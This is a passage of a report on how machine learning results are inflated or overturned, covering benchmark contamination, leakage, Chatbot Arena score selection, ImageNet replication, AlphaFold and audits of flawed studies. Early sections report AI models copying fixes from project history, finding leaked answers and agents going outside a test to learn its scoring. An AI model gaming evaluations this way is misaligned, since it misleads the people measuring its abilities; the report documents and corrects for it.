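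A company can avoid contamination by keeping its benchmark private, but then outsiders can't look for broken tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal software benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

### Answers found during the test

Models that can run commands or search the web may find an answer during the test, even if they haven't memorised it. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct fix from the project's recorded history. This is leakage, because a programmer facing a new bug has no existing fix to look up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside a test to learn how it was scored.

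The effect on a score can be small. BrowseComp tests models on questions whose answers are difficult to find on the web. After improving its methods for detecting cheating, Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way when several copies of the model worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic also found 11 such answers from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model got only five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

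For Opus 4.6 working alone, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score by 0.24 points. Doing the same to all 11 answers from the group version would have lowered its score by nearly 0.9 points, almost four times as much as the rerun did. A rerun is a fairer correction because a model that found a leaked answer might still have solved the problem without it. Neither method corrects for undetected cheating.

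### Choosing which score to publish

A company can also improve its position in rankings such as the popular Chatbot Arena by testing many models and publishing only the best result. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions there privately shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

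The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the scores. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is unsurprising, since the margins of error were about 20 points each, but a company that published only the higher score would gain several places without having a better model. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average, by the same calculation as for the best of 20 training runs.

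That figure doesn't measure Meta's actual advantage. Its 27 versions presumably differed, so the best one may really have been better, and more votes would have reduced the role of luck. Singh and colleagues did not have the private versions' scores. When they entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's questions to train on. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

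### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

People can read too much into a benchmark score even when the tests are sound and there is no contamination. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is meant to measure whether models can do software engineering on their own. But the developers who screened it estimated that only 45 of its 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model handles projects that take weeks.

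For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness". These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

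Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and judge it a generally valid test of school arithmetic. Its creators had described it more broadly, as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". The problems also require reading comprehension and calculation, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which skill was missing. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring these skills separately.

Researchers can also check benchmarks against one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. SWE-Bench Pro did badly on this check for at least one system. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests that The Decoder lists. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another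 coding benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

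## Which celebrated results held up, and which debunkings failed?

Researchers worried about overused benchmarks long before large language models. Their main concern was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that many famous advances in image recognition in the 2010s relied on. Teams tested on the same images for years and kept whichever settings scored best. This is a form of leakage, so some of the progress might not have been real.

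### A second test for ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took the photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, kept to a similar upload period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions as before. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set.

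Later papers often cite this drop as evidence that researchers had overfitted to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that this was an unlikely cause. They split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of reusing the test + difference in difficulty + chance.

With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point at most. To separate reuse from difficulty, they compared older and newer models. Newer models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if reuse were to blame, they should have lost more. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, the relationship was roughly

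new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model at 60% fell to about 46%, and one at 80% fell to about 69%. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one. The best model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its lead over AlexNet was therefore 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. The order of the models barely changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) is one of the papers that report this finding correctly.

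Recht and colleagues acknowledged that test reuse might have caused every model's score to drop by about the same number of points, which their comparison could not detect. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the new test was built. Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of old and new photographs by the share of workers who accepted each label, but had asked only about ten workers per photograph. If 60% of all workers would accept the label on a confusing photograph, at least eight out of ten will accept it about one time in six, making the photograph look easy. The new pool from Flickr contained more confusing photographs than the old test set, which ImageNet's creators had already filtered, so more of them got through by luck.

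Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to 40 workers per photograph. On average, workers accepted the label 85.2% of the time for old photographs and 80.7% for new ones. Correcting for this difference explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6, give or take 1.5. On this estimate, reuse accounts for at most 3.6 points. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) discusses another possible explanation, that the two sets differ in how many photographs show several objects.

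The claim that image recognition had improved enormously held up. The accuracy figures are less reliable. When Recht and colleagues used only the photographs that workers accepted most often, the models scored about two percentage points higher than on the original test.

### Thousands of entries, little overfitting

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test because it divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on the public part after each attempt, but the private part decides the winner. If entrants fit their models to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

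*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was usually less than one point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy had larger gaps. One of these had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very small test sets. One public test set had 90 items, and another competition drew all its brain recordings from seven people.

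These results are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which picking the best of 20 runs added 6.6 points, because that test had only 200 items. The accuracy competition with the most entries had 35,247 of them and 249,344 public test items. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on that many items is 0.1 points, so the best of 35,247 equally good and independent entries would score only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy. With 90 items, the standard error is 5.3 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, far more than the 34 people in the retracted study of suicidal thoughts.

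Rankings of language models are not necessarily as stable as ImageNet's. According to the essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNet models all learned from the same training images, whereas companies choose their own text to train language models. A worse model may therefore rank higher because it had more practice on questions like those in the test. The essay's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders.

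### Proteins that nobody had published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Its developers could easily have overestimated its accuracy, because related proteins have similar shapes, and the tens of thousands of known structures available for training could have included relatives of the test proteins.

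CASP, a contest held every two years, guards against leakage by using protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped judge the 2020 contest, describe CASP as doubly blind because entrants can't see the answers and judges don't know which team made which prediction.

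*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in that contest was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Both error figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.

Even in a blind contest, the training data can still contain close relatives of the test cases, as it did in the drug-binding benchmark. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains released after its training data ended, leaving out chains that closely resembled a structure in that data. The median error rose only to 1.46 ångströms, even though these were whole chains, which are harder to predict accurately than the separate sections in the contest. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable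 each prediction is, and those estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy.

Researchers have since compared AlphaFold's predictions with many more experimental structures, as *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes. All three authors work for Google DeepMind, but the experimental structures come from laboratories around the world, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

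### Mammograms read with AI

Most of the failed medical models in earlier sections were never tested on new patients. AI support for breast cancer screening, by contrast, was tested in a randomised trial in Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

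Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings because screening missed them or because they grew quickly. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%. AI narrowly met this standard, and the apparent reduction could be chance.

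Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds, so the published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have caused harm. The gain did appear for invasive cancers, which makes this less worrying.

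*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So the claim that AI support is safe and finds more cancers has held up, but the claim that it prevents interval cancers is still unproven. The result applies to radiologists working with AI, not to AI alone.

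### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If contamination explained most of the progress in language models, models should improve more slowly on private benchmarks, whose questions they can't have seen. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from 60 language benchmarks. It counts 29 of them as saturated, meaning they no longer reliably separate the top models, and finds no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

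This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks were saturated, whether private or not, all four private ones would still be unsaturated one time in 16 by chance. So even the most favourable result possible for private benchmarks would not have been convincing.

The count of 29 also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The measure divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error, and a benchmark counts as saturated if the result is below about 0.6. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. They treat the test as having 100 questions, so the measure is about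 0.45 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions it would be about 4.5, a clear difference between the models. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

Saturation is also an indirect way to look for contamination. It measures how closely the leading models score, and their scores could be close because the models have all mastered the task or all memorised it. The study is compatible with real progress, but GSM1k is a better test for contamination because its arithmetic problems were newly written.

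### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematical proofs avoid most of these problems. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. A valid proof is valid even if a model memorised it, and because the result isn't a score on a sample of questions, there is no test set to leak and no margin of error.

Reporting only the best results does not undermine mathematical proofs either. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The success rate of about 9% matters for judging the model, but the failures cast no doubt on the theorems it did prove. In contrast, publishing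 one training run out of 20 and leaving out the other 19 would cast plenty of doubt on the published result.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. A proof checker rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign, which human readers easily miss in a long calculation.

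People still need to check some things after Lean accepts a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company website, lists what to look for. The file might add an assumption as an axiom, or contain a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. A simple command or search can find either one. The formal statement might also differ from the famous conjecture in the title, and only a person who understands both can rule that out.

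Checking a proof cannot settle who deserves credit for it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about that work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

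The dispute doesn't affect the theorem, only what its proof shows about AI's abilities. If a model received the central idea from people, it needed less ability of its own to finish the proof. In this report's terms, that would be leakage, and it would inflate a claim about the model.

### What the surviving results share

Apart from the proofs, the results that held up were all tested on data that was new or hidden when the developers built their systems. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, Kaggle withheld the private scores until each competition ended, CASP used unpublished structures, and the Swedish trial screened women before their diagnoses were known. In the strongest cases, people could also check the outcome itself, such as a cancer or the position of an atom, and not only whether the system agreed with a label.

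These conditions give a false claim a good chance to fail, so a claim that survives them is more credible. But being tested under them doesn't make a claim true. Google Flu Trends faced new data every week after its launch, and it was less accurate than a simple projection. Such testing can also be slow. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026.

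### Puzzles with no solution

Critics can make the same mistakes as the people they criticise. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that drew worldwide attention, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy was near zero by about ten. Accuracy also collapsed on three other puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

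Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but they included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. This evaluation flaw makes those results invalid. It doesn't explain all the failures, though, because some models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

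The other objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At roughly ten tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, so the models were certain to fail. But ten disks need only about 10,000, so the limit can't explain why they failed at that size. The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve 15 disks. That is a fair point about their usefulness but weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

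The scoring may explain part of the collapse. A model passed only if every move was right, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability as disks are added. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will finish eight disks (255 moves) without error 77% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models had no trouble with river crossings, even with more than 100 pairs, once the researchers used only solvable ones. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in smaller steps. The original criticism still holds in that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, even when Shojaee and colleagues gave them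 the procedure. The broader conclusion about limits on reasoning has held up poorly, given what OpenAI's model did with the Navier–Stokes equations 15 months later.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The same arithmetic is central to an older dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

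Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in reply that the jumps came from the scoring. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, won an award at a leading conference. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the score counts only fully correct answers. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared.

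Defenders of emergence answered that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. Some experimental evidence also supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain level and then began to rise, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

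Smooth curves are also less useful for forecasting than the mirage argument might suggest. In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and several co-authors examined multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to predict. The mirage argument is still a valid warning that a jump in a score does not prove a jump inside the model, but it did not show that abilities never appear abruptly or that developers can predict them.

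### Google's chip layouts

The dispute over chip design is the hardest of the three to settle. Engineers can take weeks to decide where to put a chip's large components, such as memory blocks. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could do this in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those of human experts. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

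Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, using the code Google had released and rebuilding the parts it had not. Commercial software often produced better layouts, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked for a company that sells such software, criticized the work more broadly in *The False Dawn* (2023). *Nature* investigated, and in 2024 it left the original paper in place and added an addendum with more detail about the method.

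In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied to the critics, complaining mainly that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chip layouts before starting a new one. The replication had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, and had tested the method on older chip technology. Undertraining a method makes it look worse than it is, which distorts a comparison just as leaving its rivals untuned does.

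The reply seriously weakens the replication as a test of what Google had done, but it leaves open whether the method beats the best alternatives. Google's chip designs are confidential, so outsiders can't train or test on them, and nobody outside Google has been able to compare the fully trained program with well-tuned rivals on the chips in the original paper. Google's continued use of the method on later chips is good evidence that its layouts work, but it doesn't show that the method is the best available.

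## How often are machine learning results overturned?

Nobody appears to have drawn a sample of celebrated machine learning results and checked each one for leakage, artifacts and unfair comparisons. The cases in earlier sections were found because somebody grew suspicious, so counting them can't give a rate. The available figures come from attempts to rerun published experiments and from reviews of single fields.

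Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, came closest to such a sample. They took the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, a group with a median of 1,666 citations. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, including the paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced six fully and five partly, failed with six and got no result for five. (The paper's own table classifies some of these differently, with ten reproduced at least partly and seven failures.)

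This doesn't mean that half of the results were wrong, because in 12 of the 22 cases the team ran out of time before finishing all the experiments. The table lists XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data, as only partly reproduced, although both experiments the team completed agreed with the original. Access to code also mattered. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone.

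Rerunning an experiment is also a poor way to find leakage. If the original code copies test rows into the training set, running it again will give the same inflated score. Writing new code from the paper's description is a somewhat stricter test. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) did this for 255 papers and reproduced most of the claims in 162 of them (63.5%). Gundersen and colleagues think that figure is probably too high for the whole field, because Raff chose papers relevant to a particular software library and became practised at that kind of method.

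### The Princeton count

The 648 affected papers on Princeton University's list come from 41 reviews in 30 fields. The total alone gives no rate, because 21 of the entries don't give the number of papers examined. The other 20 do, and pooling them gives

560 affected papers / 1,014 examined = 55%.

The shares vary enormously from one review to the next, as these examples show:

| Field | Year of review | Papers examined | Papers with pitfalls | Share |
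|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 2019 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Law | 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Computer security | 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Medicine | 2023 | 65 | 27 | 42% |
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The law review supplies more than a quarter of the affected papers. Without it, the pooled share falls to 404 of 843, or 48%. The median across reviews, which weights each one equally, is about 54%. All three figures are close to half, but individual reviews range from 15% to 100%, so the figures are little use for predicting what a reviewer would find in another field.

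Five of the 20 reviews list only one fault, and it is a basic one: the lack of a separate test set. Those five account for 74 papers, which reported how well a model fitted the data it was trained on.

### Why half the papers is not half the results

Researchers tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble, which raises the reported share of papers with leakage. Suppose leakage affects 60% of papers in one-fifth of fields and 10% of papers in the rest, so the true overall share is 20%. If researchers are four times as likely to review a field in the first group, half of the reviews will come from that group, and the average share they report will be 35%.

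The list's broad definition of leakage also raises the share. If it didn't count sampling bias, the figure for the premature birth studies would fall from 88% to 54%.

A pitfall may also change the result very little. Roth's experiment found almost no effect from rescaling data before splitting it, yet a reviewer who sees this in a paper may count the paper as affected. Depression research offers an estimate of how leakage affects a whole field's conclusion. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled the results of many studies and concluded that brain scans are better than clinical information at predicting whether a treatment for depression will work. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) re-examined the studies and found that at least 20 of those using MRI scans (45%) and five of those using clinical information (38%) described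 procedures consistent with leakage. Typically, researchers had used all the patients to choose the variables, much the same fault as in the retracted study of suicidal thoughts.

Van de Mortel and van Wingen recalculated the averages without these studies. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the model predicts success for a patient who improves, divided by the odds that it predicts success for one who doesn't. Its logarithm fell from 2.53 to 2.02 for MRI and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical information. For a model that is equally accurate on both groups of patients, that corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 78% to 73% for MRI and from 69% to 66% for clinical information. MRI still predicted better than clinical information (p = 0.04), but by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough, since the excluded studies may have differed from the rest in more than leakage,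 and many of the remaining studies were small.

The count also misses errors because many reviewers read only the text of a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil war papers by going through the code, and they point out that nobody could have caught any of them from the text alone. Automatic code checkers might eventually make this practical for thousands of papers, but they are still unreliable for the faults that matter most. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) ran one on code from published papers that apply machine learning to science. In 24 of the 32 papers with suitable code, it found at least one bug that a second, stronger AI model confirmed. Most of these were lesser faults, such as code that gives slightly different results on each run. The second model confirmed only five of the 21 warnings about critical faults, a category that includes leakage.

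Most of the papers behind the Princeton total were never celebrated, and it isn't clear whether famous papers are more or less reliable than ordinary ones. The evidence that findings that fail to replicate are cited more comes from psychology, economics and social science, according to *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022). Heavily used machine learning methods get many informal tests, because other researchers build on them and notice when they don't work.

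### Criticism of the methods themselves

The Princeton list covers research that uses machine learning to reach a scientific conclusion. It excludes papers that propose new machine learning methods, which often have weak baselines. For those papers, *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that surveyed evaluation problems in areas from computer vision to recommender systems.

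The problems can be divided into two groups. *Internal validity* concerns whether a result is sound on its own benchmark. Duplicated test images, untuned baselines and test sets that are too small all threaten it. *External validity* concerns whether progress on one benchmark carries over to related tasks or to real use. For example, the pneumonia model did worse on X-rays from a new hospital. A result can have the first kind of validity without the second, so "overturned" can mean that the published comparison was wrong or only that it doesn't hold elsewhere.

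Two of their examples show how large an unnoticed internal problem can be. In reinforcement learning, different teams had written their own versions of an algorithm called TRPO. On a simulated running task, the best version earned a reward of nearly 2,000 and another earned 500, so a new method that earned about 2,000 could look four times as good as TRPO or no better, depending on which version it was compared with. In machine translation, unreported choices about how to prepare the text could shift BLEU, the standard score, by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between the best and second-best systems on one dataset was 0.14 points.

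Liao and colleagues found weak baselines in one area after another. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 did better than every neural approach developed through 2019. They also report that reusing test sets had caused little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks besides ImageNet.

None of this gives a rate of overturned results, because all 107 surveys were written to describe problems. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) was also written to describe problems. It reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on evaluation in language research and related fields, and sorts their complaints into 22 recurring concerns, including artifacts, contamination and leaderboards. It shows that researchers have known about most of these faults for a long time, but not how often the faults ruin a result.

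### Audits of single fields

In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments that train models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Unlike most reviewers, they sampled at random, selecting 101 of an estimated 1,585 such experiments published between 2019 and 2023, about 20 from each year. Two people read each paper.

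The readers found 427 issues in the sampled papers, and only one paper had none. Nearly half of the issues were faults of reporting or access, including 82 papers with no link to their code and 50 behind a paywall. The issue most likely to invalidate a result was the lack of any test on held-out data, which affected 24 papers. The readers couldn't tell whether seven others had one. Because the sample was random, it supports an estimate that 24% of papers in the whole field lack such a test, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

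Papers with more citations tended to have fewer issues, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). Destefanis and colleagues conclude that citation counts are no guide to quality. They did not rerun any experiments, so they can't tell how many of the results would have changed. In an earlier audit of 49 papers in the same field, members of the team had found demonstrable errors in 22.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed a way to check reported scores without the code or data. It relies on the fact that scores computed from the same test must be consistent with each other. Suppose a test set has ten sick patients and ten healthy ones, and a paper reports that the model correctly identified 80% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The model must have classified eight sick patients and nine healthy ones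 correctly, so its accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. If the paper reports 88%, no possible set of answers gives those three numbers. Their software searches all the possible counts, allowing for rounding.

The check can also identify a particular leak. One of the papers on premature birth reported scores that could not have come from five-fold cross-validation on the dataset's 38 premature births and 262 others. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing those cases into five parts, and none could have produced the scores. The scores were consistent with a test set containing 244 premature births, the number the team would have had if it had added artificial recordings before splitting the data.

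They had used an earlier version of the check on 100 papers about tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina. About 30% of the scores were impossible under either of the two usual ways of scoring these images. (Destefanis and colleagues retell this as 30% of 100 highly cited papers, but the original figure is a share of scores, and Fazekas and Kovács don't describe the papers as highly cited.)

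The other 70% revealed a more widespread problem. Each photograph shows a bright disc surrounded by a black border that makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some teams scored only the disc and others the whole image, often without saying which. Any program can correctly label the border as containing no blood vessels, so a method that is 94% accurate inside the disc will score 0.7 × 94% + 30% = 95.8% on the whole image. Most of the papers mixed the two kinds of score in one ranking, so a method could rank higher without being any better.

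Fazekas and Kovács also checked the ten most-cited papers from a survey on classifying skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two of these had no inconsistencies, three had a few that might be typing errors, and two had serious ones. In one of the last two, the cause was an unusual definition of the scores. In the other, they found no explanation for a reported accuracy higher than the model's accuracy on either group of patients, which is impossible because overall accuracy is an average of the two. Later papers still cited both sets of scores for comparison.

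Leakage was more common in research on detecting schizophrenia from EEG recordings. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) examined 95 papers and found a leaky split between training and test data in 41, leaky selection of features in 34, and both in 14. At least 61 papers, or 64%, therefore had leakage. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without it. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reviewed 44 studies and likewise found that near-perfect accuracies were more common where the methods were weaker. Both reviews compare different studies, so some of the gap may have other causes.

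*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that a new method's reported advantage over other methods was due to chance. More than 80% of the papers it covered claimed that a new method outperformed others. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of papers on classification and 53% of papers on outlining structures in images. The share of claims that are actually false could be much lower than these figures. If each of 100 claims had a 10% chance of being false, all 100 would exceed the 5% threshold, but only about ten would be false.

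*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to count mistakes in papers from top AI conferences. The average at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263. With averages that high, a mistake somewhere in a paper is normal and is little evidence against the main result.

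### What range does the evidence allow?

In applied science, reviews typically found pitfalls in about half of the papers, though only in fields that somebody thought worth reviewing. The share of overturned results is probably lower. In two fields, critics redid the analyses and overturned the main claims of four of 12 papers on civil war (33%) and 11 of 24 on premature birth (46%). Neither field was chosen at random, so the share for applied papers in general could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly half. The random sample of papers on software defect prediction doesn't narrow this range because nobody redid those experiments.

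Claims that a new method beats older ones have done worse when people retested them, but most have never been retested. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues identified 18 neural recommender systems but could run only seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. The failure rate for all 18 is therefore between 33% (6 of 18), if the other 11 would all have held up, and 94% (17 of 18), if none would have.

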